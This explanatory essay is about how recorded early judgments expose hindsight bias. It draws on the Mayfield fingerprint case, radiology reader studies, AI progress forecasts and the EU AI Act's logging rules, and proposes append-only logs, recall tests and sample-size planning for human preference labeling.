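On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked for help through Interpol. An FBI examiner marked seven points where ridges in one of the prints ended or split, then ran a computer search of millions of stored prints. The search returned 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. On 19 March the FBI Laboratory concluded that the print was his. A second examiner verified the match and a unit chief agreed.

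The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May an independent expert appointed by the court agreed with the FBI that the print was Mayfield's, but the same day Spanish police reported that it belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield the next day, and the FBI later apologised.

*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, attributed much of the error to an extraordinary coincidence. Ten points in the crime-scene print were arranged much like points in both men's fingerprints. But the review also found that the examiner had reasoned circularly, reading features of Mayfield's clear print back into the blurred one.

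After seeing Mayfield's print, the examiner changed the type or position of five of the seven original points, and each change improved the match. Daoud's prints later showed that four of those five had been right the first time. The examiner also relied on five features that had no counterpart in Daoud's prints, which raised the number of matching points from 10 to 15.

The investigators could work this out only because the examiner had entered the seven points to run the search. FBI procedures didn't require examiners to write down what they saw before making a comparison, and examiners usually don't enter every feature they notice. The Office of the Inspector General warned that with such an incomplete record, an examiner "may lose track of which came first", the features in the crime-scene print or the ones that the suspect's print suggested.

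Interviewing the examiner was no substitute for checking the earlier coding. The examiner told the investigators that it was normal practice to ignore that coding during a comparison and look at the print afresh. The examiner may have honestly changed their interpretation rather than misremembered it, but an examiner who doesn't look back at the first reading doesn't have to explain why it was wrong.

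### Marking the crime-scene print first

According to *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), the FBI's rewritten procedures require examiners to finish analysing a crime-scene print, and document the analysis on photographs and in notes, before they look at any known print. If they later want to use a feature they hadn't marked, they must mark it on a second photograph. An examiner who decides during the comparison that a print is too poor to use crosses out the earlier verdict with a single line and initials it, so anyone can still read it.

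The rules don't forbid reinterpretation or tell examiners to give less weight to features they noticed late, though the training materials urge caution.

The laboratory also introduced blind verification, in which a second examiner works from an unmarked photograph without knowing what the first one concluded. A supervisor picks the second examiner from a different team, where people are less likely to have overheard discussion of the case. Examiners told the investigators that they couldn't guess the original conclusion from the package they received.

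The Office of the Inspector General thought full documentation might be too burdensome for database searches that produce no identification, but the FBI required it for those searches too. The FBI limited blind verification mainly to cases that depend on a single print, because staff found decoy prints difficult and slow to prepare. In an ordinary verification, the second examiner still knows that the first one found a match.

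The evidence that the new procedures prevent mistakes is thin. The laboratory said in 2011 that it had issued no report with a known fingerprint error since the Mayfield case, but such errors are hard to discover. The Mayfield error came to light because another country's police found the right man. The laboratory also blindly rechecked 174 identifications from 1999 to 2004 that, like Mayfield's, rested on a single print found through the database, and it confirmed all of them. That is reassuring, although zero errors in 174 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.7%. Because examiners made those identifications before the reforms, the result suggests that the Mayfield error was unusual but is not evidence that the reforms work.

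Audits can also lapse without anyone deciding to end them. After the Mayfield case, officials began checking each month whether the cases of prisoners facing execution involved FBI fingerprint evidence. The checks stopped in 2008, when the employee who supplied the names went on leave and nobody took over. The laboratory later reviewed the missed cases and found no errors.

There is better evidence that a locked first analysis reveals changes that would otherwise be invisible. The test in *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations* followed the same order as the new FBI rules. Examiners marked the crime-scene print and recorded whether it was usable before the software displayed the known print. All 170 examiners, who each received 22 pairs of prints, revised some of their markings after seeing the known print. They added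 or deleted points in 90.3% of the comparisons they declared a match.

Revision is therefore routine, so a reviewer can't treat every change as a sign of bias. A reviewer might have found it unusual that five of the seven points were reinterpreted, but only if they had the original seven for comparison.

### Limits on later changes

An earlier proposal called sequential unmasking lets examiners change their first analysis as much as they like, provided they document the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, argue with several colleagues that this isn't enough, because documenting a biased change only makes the bias easier to see. Their alternative, linear sequential unmasking, keeps the order of work and adds limits. They suggest several:

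- Cap the number of changes, perhaps as a share of the whole analysis.
- Let examiners add features but not delete any.
- Have examiners record how confident they are in each feature at the start. They could then revise tentative features fairly freely, while a change to a confident one would trigger a blind review or be prohibited.

Confidence ratings would also show early on when an examiner is unsure about most of a print. Several people could then analyse it separately and agree on its features before any of them sees a suspect's print.

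The Mayfield case shows how much the choice of limit matters. Almost any cap would have stopped an examiner from changing five points out of seven. The ban on deletions would have protected the four points that were right at first but allowed the five features that weren't there, because the examiner added them. Nobody can say what the confidence rule would have done, because the examiner didn't record a confidence level.

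Every limit also has a drawback, because the known print sometimes draws attention to a real mistake. Dror and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their proposal as a balance, but they report no trial of it. Adoption has also been difficult. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions*, from CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, notes that laboratories had received little concrete guidance on using an expanded version of the method.

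### Radiologists who read the scan twice

A sequential reader study tests whether software helps radiologists. Each radiologist first reads a scan unaided and records a judgment, such as how likely the patient is to have cancer and whether to call them back. The radiologist then sees the software's output and records a second judgment, but cannot change the first. The researchers know from biopsies or later scans which patients had cancer, so they can score both judgments.

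Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans of patients with cancer and finds 70 of the cancers without the software and 76 with it. The software may have helped the radiologist find six more without losing any, or it may have helped them find 14 more and led them to dismiss eight they had already found. Comparing the paired readings shows which happened. If the researchers kept only the final readings and asked afterwards where the software had helped, the radiologist would have to remember 100 first impressions while knowing the software's result for each scan.

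The design takes fairly little of the radiologists' time, because one sitting produces both readings. But the aided reading is also a second look at the scan, which might help even without software. Radiologists who know that help is coming may also try less hard the first time. Researchers can avoid both problems by holding the aided and unaided readings in separate sessions, weeks apart, but this takes more of the radiologists' time.

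When a mammogram reveals breast cancer, doctors often look back at the patient's previous mammogram, which a radiologist had called normal, to see whether the cancer was already there. Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000), in *Potential Contribution of Computer-aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography*, collected 427 such earlier mammograms. Reviewers who knew about the cancer could see it on 286 of them (67%). Panels of radiologists then reviewed those 286 without knowing about the cancer. Based on their judgments, only 115 warranted calling the patient back, or 27% of the original 427.

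An audit that counted every visible cancer as missed would thus report about two and a half times as many misses as one that relied on blinded reviewers. Hindsight explains only part of the difference. The first audit also uses a looser standard, because a faint shadow may be visible without being suspicious enough to act on. That is a good reason not to treat the number of visible cancers as a count of mistakes.

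The original radiologist's report records a conclusion reached before the outcome was known, but it may not record whether the radiologist noticed the shadow and dismissed it or never saw it. Blinded reviewers can't recover that either, because they show what other people would have said without knowing the outcome, as in Fischhoff's hypothetical design. Blinded review also takes more work than looking back, since it requires recruiting several radiologists who don't know the case and keeping the diagnosis from them.

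### Changes that must not hide the earlier entry

Medical research also has a legal rule that protects old entries. The US regulation 21 CFR Part 11 covers electronic records that companies keep under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. *Comparison of FDA and EU Regulations for Audit Trails* (McDowall, 2014) describes the regulation's requirements for an audit trail, the log of changes to a record. The computer must generate, time-stamp and secure the trail, which must cover the record from creation to deletion. Changes must not obscure earlier entries, so if a researcher changes a tumour's recorded size from 12 to 21 millimetres, both numbers must remain. The European Union's equivalent is less specific about audit trails, but it does require systems to record who made an entry.

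An audit trail protects less than a locked judgment does. Authorised users can still change the current value, and the trail doesn't ensure that they made the first entry before learning the outcome. It also helps only if somebody reads it.

The FDA acknowledged companies' concerns that some readings of Part 11 would make compliance much more expensive than anyone had expected and discourage innovation without much benefit to public health. The agency said it did not intend to enforce several requirements, including the one on audit trails, while it re-examined the rule. However, *Audit Trail Requirements in Electronic GxP Systems*, a guide by the consulting firm The FDA Group, quotes the agency's 2003 guidance that companies must still follow any other applicable rules against obscuring previous entries.

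### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Forecasters make their judgments before the outcome is known, so a forecast written down at the time is a record that the outcome can't have influenced. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened and concluded that most people had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

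| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
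| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Asking people in October 2026 what they had predicted would not have produced this table, because hindsight bias would have pulled their answers towards the faster progress that occurred and made the error Todd found look smaller. If someone had forecast 32% on FrontierMath and their memory had moved a third of the way towards the 94% that AI reached, they would recall about 53%, and their error would look like 41 points instead of 62. People's memories would shift by different amounts, so the ranking of the groups might also change.

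Todd's case suggests another way memory can mislead. In March 2025 Todd published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused Todd of falling for company hype. Todd's later forecasts for the mathematics and programming tests were also higher than most. Someone in that position could easily remember, correctly, having been more optimistic than others and infer that their forecasts had been high enough, but the written record shows that Todd's were far too low.

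Knowing the real errors made it possible to look for their causes, and Todd names two. One was hesitating between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, which led to forecasts in between. The other was misjudging how test scores grow. Under steady progress, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Todd says correcting these mistakes made later forecasts more accurate. This is the kind of learning that Fischhoff thought hindsight bias would prevent, although the evidence here is one forecaster's account.

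A written record can't stop people from choosing which forecasts to score. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts for the end of 2025 look much better. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. Their one large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where they underestimated the result by 20 points. These forecasts looked only about a year ahead, which may be why they did better. In both reviews the large errors were underestimates, but whether "almost everyone" is accurate depends on which forecasters and forecasts a reviewer picks.

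The wording of a forecast matters as much as its date. Todd's 2025 article gave numbers for what a continuing trend would imply, not formal predictions, so the resulting score is vague, with about three on track and "three or four" too slow. Where Todd made formal forecasts with stated ranges, the count is exact: three outcomes fell inside the range and two were well above it.

Todd made the formal forecasts for a three-year panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. One question asked people what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress. The institute's report wrongly presented the answers as the probability of each scenario. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised the report after critics pointed this out. The critics could catch the error because the original question was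 available alongside the answers.

Who can alter a forecast depends on where it is stored. A panel can keep the original answers and record any change of mind as a new forecast. An author can edit a web page, and an outside copy helps reveal only the edits made after it was taken. The archived copy of the 2025 article that Todd links to dates from February 2026, so by itself it can't show what the page said in the first eleven months.

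The main costs are effort and patience. Todd describes the panel forecasts as rushed, and a forecast for 2030 can't be scored for years.

### Do people defend what they wrote down?

Asking people for an early judgment might make them cling to it. Someone who has put a view on record may want to seem consistent, or may stop looking for reasons to doubt it. If so, locking would preserve first judgments but make the final ones worse.

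Spanish police reported on 13 April that their own comparison was negative. Two days later, before finding out why, the FBI's examiners declared themselves "absolutely confident" in their match. The Office of the Inspector General blamed overconfidence and said the laboratory should have given the prints to a new examiner who hadn't committed to a conclusion. But the examiners were defending a final verdict that colleagues had endorsed. The examiner who made notes at the first look dropped most of them without asking why, rather than defend them.

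The 170 examiners in the fingerprint test also revised their first markings very often. But adding a detail is easier than reversing a decision, so their revisions are weak evidence about people who have already committed to an answer.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this more directly. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays with an AI tool. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, while others had to record a provisional answer first. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion, and they rated its advice as less useful. Recording the provisional answer did not make them slower overall.

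The objection has some force, because answering early protected these radiologists from bad advice but also made them resist good advice. Which effect matters more depends on how often the AI is right. The reluctance to consult a colleague is more worrying, because it suggests committing to an answer made people less open to help in general. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only 19 participants, all specialists in one field.

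Dror and colleagues' confidence ratings might reduce the problem, since examiners can more easily abandon a view they marked as tentative. Blind verification avoids it because the second examiner has no earlier answer to defend. It takes a second person's time, so the FBI reserves it for cases where a mistake is most likely.

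## Logs and audits for an AI feedback pipeline

Most preference datasets record which response a rater chose but little about how they chose it. PreferRead, a dataset that de Langis and colleagues released in November 2025, records much more. Three crowdworkers judged each of its 1,000 pairs of responses, which came from HH-RLHF. The software blurred the text except around the mouse pointer, so it could log which words each person uncovered, in what order and for how long. Each of the 300 participants compared ten pairs and picked a reason for each choice, such as "More Accurate", from a short list.

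### What mouse tracking shows about a judgment

Participants went back to something they had already read in 54% of trials. They reread the response they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials and the one they rejected in 25.4%. Of those who went back to anything, 74% ended on the response they chose. This looks like a final check before submitting, as de Langis and colleagues suggest, but people may also come to favour a response because they have spent more time on it. The software didn't record which response participants preferred before they went back, so the tracks can't distinguish between these explanations.

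Participants also skipped more of the response they rejected, mostly towards the end. This makes the tracks useful for checking raters' explanations. If a rater says they rejected a response because of a false claim in its last sentence, but the log shows they never uncovered that sentence, the claim can't have been the reason. But uncovering a sentence doesn't prove that the rater paid attention to it. Whether a rater lingered on a particular word also proves little, because people normally lingered on only about 55% of the words.

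The tracks are a weak guide to which raters to trust. People who reread something agreed with other raters more often, but people who went back and forth between the two responses agreed less often. The researchers suggest flagging annotators who reread repeatedly as possibly unsure and unusually fast ones as possibly careless. A team would have to set the rereading flag carefully to avoid flagging some of its more reliable raters.

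A mouse track also doesn't include a prediction or confidence level. Evaluators who will misremember their choice next week may leave the same track as those who will remember it. The team needs a record of the judgment itself to catch a false memory.

### Recording a judgment before and after the outcome

A feedback pipeline could borrow the locked judgments that fingerprint examiners and radiologists use. For each item in the sample:

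1. The rater gives a foresight rating, says how confident they are and writes a one-sentence reason.
2. The software locks this entry and stamps it with the server's time before showing anything else.
3. The software reveals the outcome, such as whether the code ran or the claim was true.
4. The rater gives a hindsight rating as a separate entry.
5. The software stores any later change as another entry in an append-only log, where nothing earlier disappears.

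Here is how the log might look for the reviewer who gave an answer a 60% chance of being right and later remembered saying 40%:

| Entry | Date | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March | Foresight rating | 60% likely to be right, fairly confident, "it cites a named report" |
| 2 | 16 March | Outcome shown | The answer was wrong |
| 3 | 16 March | Recall of entry 1 | 40% |
| 4 | 16 March | Hindsight rating | 2 out of 5, "the report doesn't exist" |
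| 5 | 20 March | Correction of entry 4 | 1 out of 5, "I had overlooked a second false claim" |

Entries 1 and 3 show the 20-point memory error. Entry 1 also shows what made the answer convincing, and the reviewer could use that information to judge the next answer that cites a report. The reviewer legitimately changed their mind on 20 March, and entry 4 can still be read.

Entry 3 is a recall test, which a team would run on only some items. It should come before the hindsight rating, because giving a new rating could shift the evaluator's memory of the original rating towards the new one. The recall question might also influence the hindsight rating, so using different items for the two is safer where possible.

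The log needs more than the ratings themselves:

| Field | What it lets someone check |
|---|---|
| The exact text of both responses and the side each appeared on | Whether the label points to the response the rater clicked |
| A code for the rater that stays the same across sessions | Whether one person's judgments have changed |
| The wording of the question and the version of the guidelines | Whether the rules changed between two ratings |
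| When the rater opened the item and when they submitted the rating | Whether the rating came before the outcome |
| What the rater already knew, such as the outcome, a colleague's label or an AI's suggestion | Whether it was really a foresight rating |
| For a change: which entry it revises, who made it and why | Whether someone corrected a mistake or changed their mind |

A rater may hear about a failure from a colleague before the software reveals it, so the date of a rating alone can't show that the rater didn't yet know the outcome. Asking "Do you already know how this turned out?" adds one click to each rating.

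An administrator with access to the database may still be able to alter the log. A common protection is to include in each entry a code calculated from the entry before it, so that a changed entry no longer matches the code in the next one. An administrator could recalculate all the codes, so someone outside the team should regularly receive a copy of the latest one.

### What public datasets keep

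Public datasets usually contain far fewer fields. Each HH-RLHF record contains a conversation with a chosen response and a rejected one. Only one annotator judged each pair, according to de Langis and colleagues, so nobody can use the original labels to check whether raters agreed with one another or with their own earlier judgments.

Newer datasets can be just as sparse. For *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), leaders of three disability organisations rated how well AI-generated images portrayed their communities. The five fields in the example entry are an image code, the prompt, the model, the community and a score from 1 to 5. The rating page had a comment box, but the entry has no field for comments or the date. It has no field for the rater either, but the community identifies the rater because one person rated all the images for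 each community.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses almost 3.4 million sessions in which people rated the personality traits of characters. Each session has a code, but nothing links two sessions by the same person. The patterns in two random halves of the sessions correlated at 0.998, so the group's impressions were extremely stable, but nobody can tell from this release whether any one person's were. By contrast, the PRISM dataset links ratings to individuals, which let Ghafouri and colleagues compare one person's repeated ratings.

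A publisher may withhold some of its data, and protecting raters' privacy is a good reason to do so. But some information is never collected or is lost by the end of the project. Harvey and colleagues found that teams must decide whether to ask how certain annotators are, and whether to keep every label or merge them into one. Published studies often don't report these decisions. Several interviewees thought their items were truly ambiguous but merged the labels anyway because the next step required a single answer. They could have kept the separate labels alongside the merged one.

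A team can test its labeling tool in a few minutes by submitting a label, changing it, and checking whether the exported data still includes the original label.

### Recall tests with a control group

To measure hindsight bias, a team can take items whose ratings were locked before the outcome was known, tell a random half of the raters how those items turned out, and ask all the raters to recall their original ratings. The raters who aren't told the outcome are the control group, and their answers show how much recalled ratings shift through forgetting alone.

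Suppose raters originally gave a set of answers an average 60% chance of being right. Some have since forgotten their rating and guess something near the middle of the scale, which pulls the average recalled rating down to 53% even among people who never learned the outcome. These invented figures show what happens if knowing the outcome moves the recalled rating by another five points:

| | Original rating | Recalled, outcome unknown | Recalled, outcome known | Apparent shift towards the outcome | Shift after subtracting the control group's |
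|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were wrong | 60% | 53% | 48% | 12 points | 5 points |
| Answers that were right | 60% | 53% | 58% | −2 points | 5 points |

Knowing the outcome had the same effect on raters for wrong answers as for right ones, but forgetting made the measured biases differ. Without a control group, the team would find a large bias for wrong answers and a slight bias in the opposite direction for right ones, and it might wrongly conclude that raters exaggerate their doubts but not their insight.

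The team should assign people to groups after they have given their ratings and keep the control group from learning the outcomes. Groß and colleagues found that learning about some items can distort people's memories of related ones, so a rater who learns that five of a chatbot's medical answers were wrong may misremember how they rated a sixth. Revealing the outcomes for half of each rater's items is therefore riskier than revealing all the outcomes to half of the raters, though it requires far fewer people.

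### How many people a recall test needs

Suppose the team wants to detect a five-point difference between the groups, and individual shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If each person recalls one rating, the usual formula gives

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 5² ≈ 251.

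The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The number of people needed rises with the square of the precision:

| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 63 |
| 5 points | 251 |
| 2.5 points | 1,005 |

If a fifth of the participants don't return for the recall test, the team must recruit about 314 people per group to end up with 251. The team can recruit fewer people if each person recalls several ratings. The total variance is 20², or 400. Suppose 100 of this comes from stable differences between people and 300 from variation between one person's ratings. Averaging ten ratings per person cuts the variance to 100 + 300/10 = 130, so the team needs about 82 people per group to complete the test instead of 251. It can't count one person's ten ratings as ten people, because averaging them doesn't reduce the stable differences between people.

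Revealing the outcome for five of each person's ten items would reduce the number of people needed to about 40 in all, since each person would serve as their own control. This assumes that the outcome affects everyone about equally and that what people learn from the revealed items doesn't affect their recall of the others. A dozen reviewers would then be enough to detect a five-point shift if each recalled about 40 ratings.

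For preference labels, the team would compare how often people in each group recall their choice correctly. The team would need about 150 people per group to detect a fall from 75% to 60% if each person recalled one choice.

### Rating the same item again

Blind re-rating checks test-retest reliability without showing evaluators their earlier ratings, but it doesn't measure what they remember. Two papers from November 2026 used it with very different intervals between ratings.

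Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight annotators rate the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. Each annotator saw three of the pairs again, with the responses in the opposite order and at least 12 other items in between. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and their two ratings never differed by more than one point. By comparison, ratings by two different annotators were within one point of each other only 78% to 84% of the time.

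With only 24 repeats, the 16 matches are compatible with a true match rate from about 47% to 82%. Some annotators may also have recognised a pair and repeated their answer from memory, which would make their judgments look more stable than they were.

In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers*, one community leader rated the same images twice, six months apart. The two sets of ratings agreed moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.54 (a measure that penalises large differences more than small ones), and most changes were by one point. The researchers looked at examples and concluded that the rater's judgment had become more refined, since some of the lower second ratings reflected mistakes in the images that the rater had missed before, such as a blindfold on a blind person.

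The explanation is plausible because the mistakes are visible in the images, but the rater also had fewer images to judge the second time and may have had more time for each. If the second ratings are better, some of the first ones were wrong, which matters to anyone training a model on them. Asking the rater to recall a few of the old scores would have shown whether they knew their standards had changed.

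In *Unifying Image Quality Assessment Datasets* (2026), researchers excluded two of 42 people because their ratings of the same image varied widely on more than two of the repeated images. For the other 40, they averaged each person's repeated ratings of an image. The average is probably more accurate than either rating, but if a team keeps only averages, nobody can later check whether raters drifted in one direction.

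Re-rating has problems besides its cost. Amidei notes that it can make raters more careless, because they get tired and relax their standards. Harvey and colleagues point out that there is also no agreed interval between the two ratings. A short interval lets people repeat the rating they remember, while a long one gives them time to change their minds for good reasons. A team could use both, repeating some items on the same day and others after a month.

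### Showing raters the wrong choice on purpose

In a swapped-choice probe, a team repeats Wu's experiment with its own raters, asking them to explain why they chose a response they actually rejected. The share of swaps the raters report indicates how far the team can rely on them to notice a mislabelled choice.

The probe works only if it deceives people. Wu obtained consent for the study but described it as an evaluation of AI responses. At the end, participants read an explanation of the deception and could withdraw their data without losing their payment. Nobody withdrew, though people who have just finished a short paid task have little reason to do so. Wu says this kind of deception is standard in choice blindness research and poses no foreseeable harm.

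Probes that secretly swap a rater's recorded choice are harder to justify in a workplace than in an experiment, because employees haven't volunteered and may feel tricked. Swaps can also change what people prefer and remember, so a probe might affect the labels it is meant to protect. A team that uses probes should choose items that raters won't see again, keep the resulting explanations out of the training data, tell raters about the swap soon afterwards and never use the results to assess individuals.

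Frequent probes might make raters less likely to report real bugs. Raters who know that their employer plants wrong labels could easily mistake a genuine error for another test, much as the participants in Grassi and colleagues' study who stayed silent thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

Pairs of identical responses can test annotators' attention without misleading them about their own choices. Qiu and colleagues included such pairs, and annotators gave them the highest similarity score in 46 of 48 ratings. However, these pairs don't test whether annotators remember their choices.

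### Surveying the same people again

A repeated survey is useful when the judgment concerns a long period, such as how much an AI tool has helped over the past year. The team asks the same people the same question on two dates. On the later date, it also asks what they said before. The answers separate real change from remembered change:

remembered change = (later answer − first answer) − (recalled answer − first answer).

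Suppose a programmer says in 2026 that AI doubles the value of their work. In 2027 they say AI multiplies it by 2.5, and recall having said 1.6 the year before. Their estimate has risen by 0.5, but they remember a rise of 0.9. A survey conducted only in 2027 would have recorded a rise of 0.9, and the programmer's answers would have looked consistent.

The survey needs a code that links each person's answers. Its results can be misleading if the people who stop answering differ from those who continue. For example, programmers who gave up on a tool may not want to answer a second survey about it. The survey also needs a control group if it is meant to measure the effect of specific news, such as a published test of the tool.

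### Which record helps with which error

| What went wrong | What can help | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| A rater misremembers a label that is still in the database | Looking up the label. A recall test shows how far to trust raters' memories in general. | Nothing, if the stored label is right |
| Someone overwrote the label | An append-only log, if it was running at the time, or an old backup | The original label. Blind re-rating produces only a new one. |
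| The tool attached the choice to the wrong response | A log of which side each response appeared on and where the rater clicked | The real choice, if the tool didn't log this. A swapped-choice probe shows only how often raters notice such errors. |
| A rater gives reasons that didn't produce the choice | Mouse tracking, which can rule out some reasons | The real reason |
| Nobody asked for a rating until the outcome was known | Locked foresight ratings, for future items. For past ones, reviewers who don't know the outcome can show how the item looks without it. | What the original reviewer thought, or would have thought |

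No audit can undo the last error. Subtracting the average bias measured in a recall test doesn't work for individuals. In the invented example above, people who knew an answer was wrong recalled their ratings as 12 points too low on average. If a reviewer who never gave a rating now says "I would have said 40%", the corrected figure is 52%. But with a standard deviation of 20 points, the plausible range runs from about 13% to 91%, so it is unclear whether the reviewer would have trusted the answer. The correction also assumes that imagined ratings shift as much as remembered ones.

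A correction could still be useful for a group of reviewers. If 100 reviewers made such statements, the team could estimate their average much more precisely, as long as the bias it had measured also applied to those reviewers.

### Costs, surveillance and the effect of being asked

Storage is cheap, and the main expense is paying people for their time. De Langis and colleagues paid each participant $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons. At that rate, a recall test with 628 people in the first session and 502 of them in the second would cost about $3,400, excluding fees and staff time. A company that trains models on human feedback could afford this occasionally, but collecting a reason, two ratings and a recalled rating for every label would make little sense. A random sample of items is enough to estimate how large the errors are. Locking every judgment is worth the effort for decisions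 that people may later investigate, such as approving a model for release.

The log would also record in detail how each person works, including their speed, doubts and mistakes. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that mouse tracks can help identify people. Managers may be tempted to use this data against workers. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although the tasks were probably unclear.

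Penalizing raters for what the logs show would be unfair and would also distort the data. Raters who expect a penalty for changing a label will leave mistakes uncorrected, and those who expect a penalty for low confidence will claim to be sure. The team could reduce the risk by storing raters' names separately from the codes that identify them in the log, reporting results only for groups, and promising in writing that audits won't affect pay. If a rater asks for their data to be removed, the team may be able to keep the log and delete only the link between name and code, but the rater's written reasons could still identify them.

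Asking for a judgment can change it. Raters who have to give a reason may favour the response that is easier to defend, and those who commit to an early answer may resist good advice later, as some of the veterinary radiologists did. PreferRead's method also affected reading. Some pilot participants complained that revealing text with the mouse slowed them down, while others said it helped them concentrate. A team can measure the effect of the foresight questions by leaving them out for a random group of raters and comparing their later ratings with everyone else's.

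Recall tests also become less useful once raters expect them. Raters who have taken one may start keeping notes, and the next test would then measure how good the notes are. The note-taking might be a welcome side effect, but the team would need new raters to find out how well people remember without notes.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging rules in the European Union's AI Act mainly concern what an AI system does in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must be able to automatically record events throughout their lifetime that are relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system. The Act doesn't specify exactly which data to record, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* guide.

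The EU AI Act has more specific logging rules for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. This list doesn't include what those people concluded, how sure they were or whether they changed their minds.

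Companies that provide high-risk systems must keep these logs for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* page. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the same duty for organisations that use the systems. Six months is short for checking people's memories. METR asked people in 2026 about their work a year earlier, and Todd scored forecasts up to 18 months old.

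The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, according to the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory. So the logging articles probably don't cover preference labels that a company collects to train a model before its release. Other parts of the Act deal with training data and documentation.

None of these logging duties applies yet, because an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page). Under the new dates, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already on the market by then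 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Some professional advice goes further than Article 12. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for the original deadline of August 2026, tells organisations to document the named reviewer, their authority to decide, what should trigger an intervention and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Such a record would show who intervened and when. But it would not show the doubts of a reviewer who let the system continue, unless someone had asked about them at the time.
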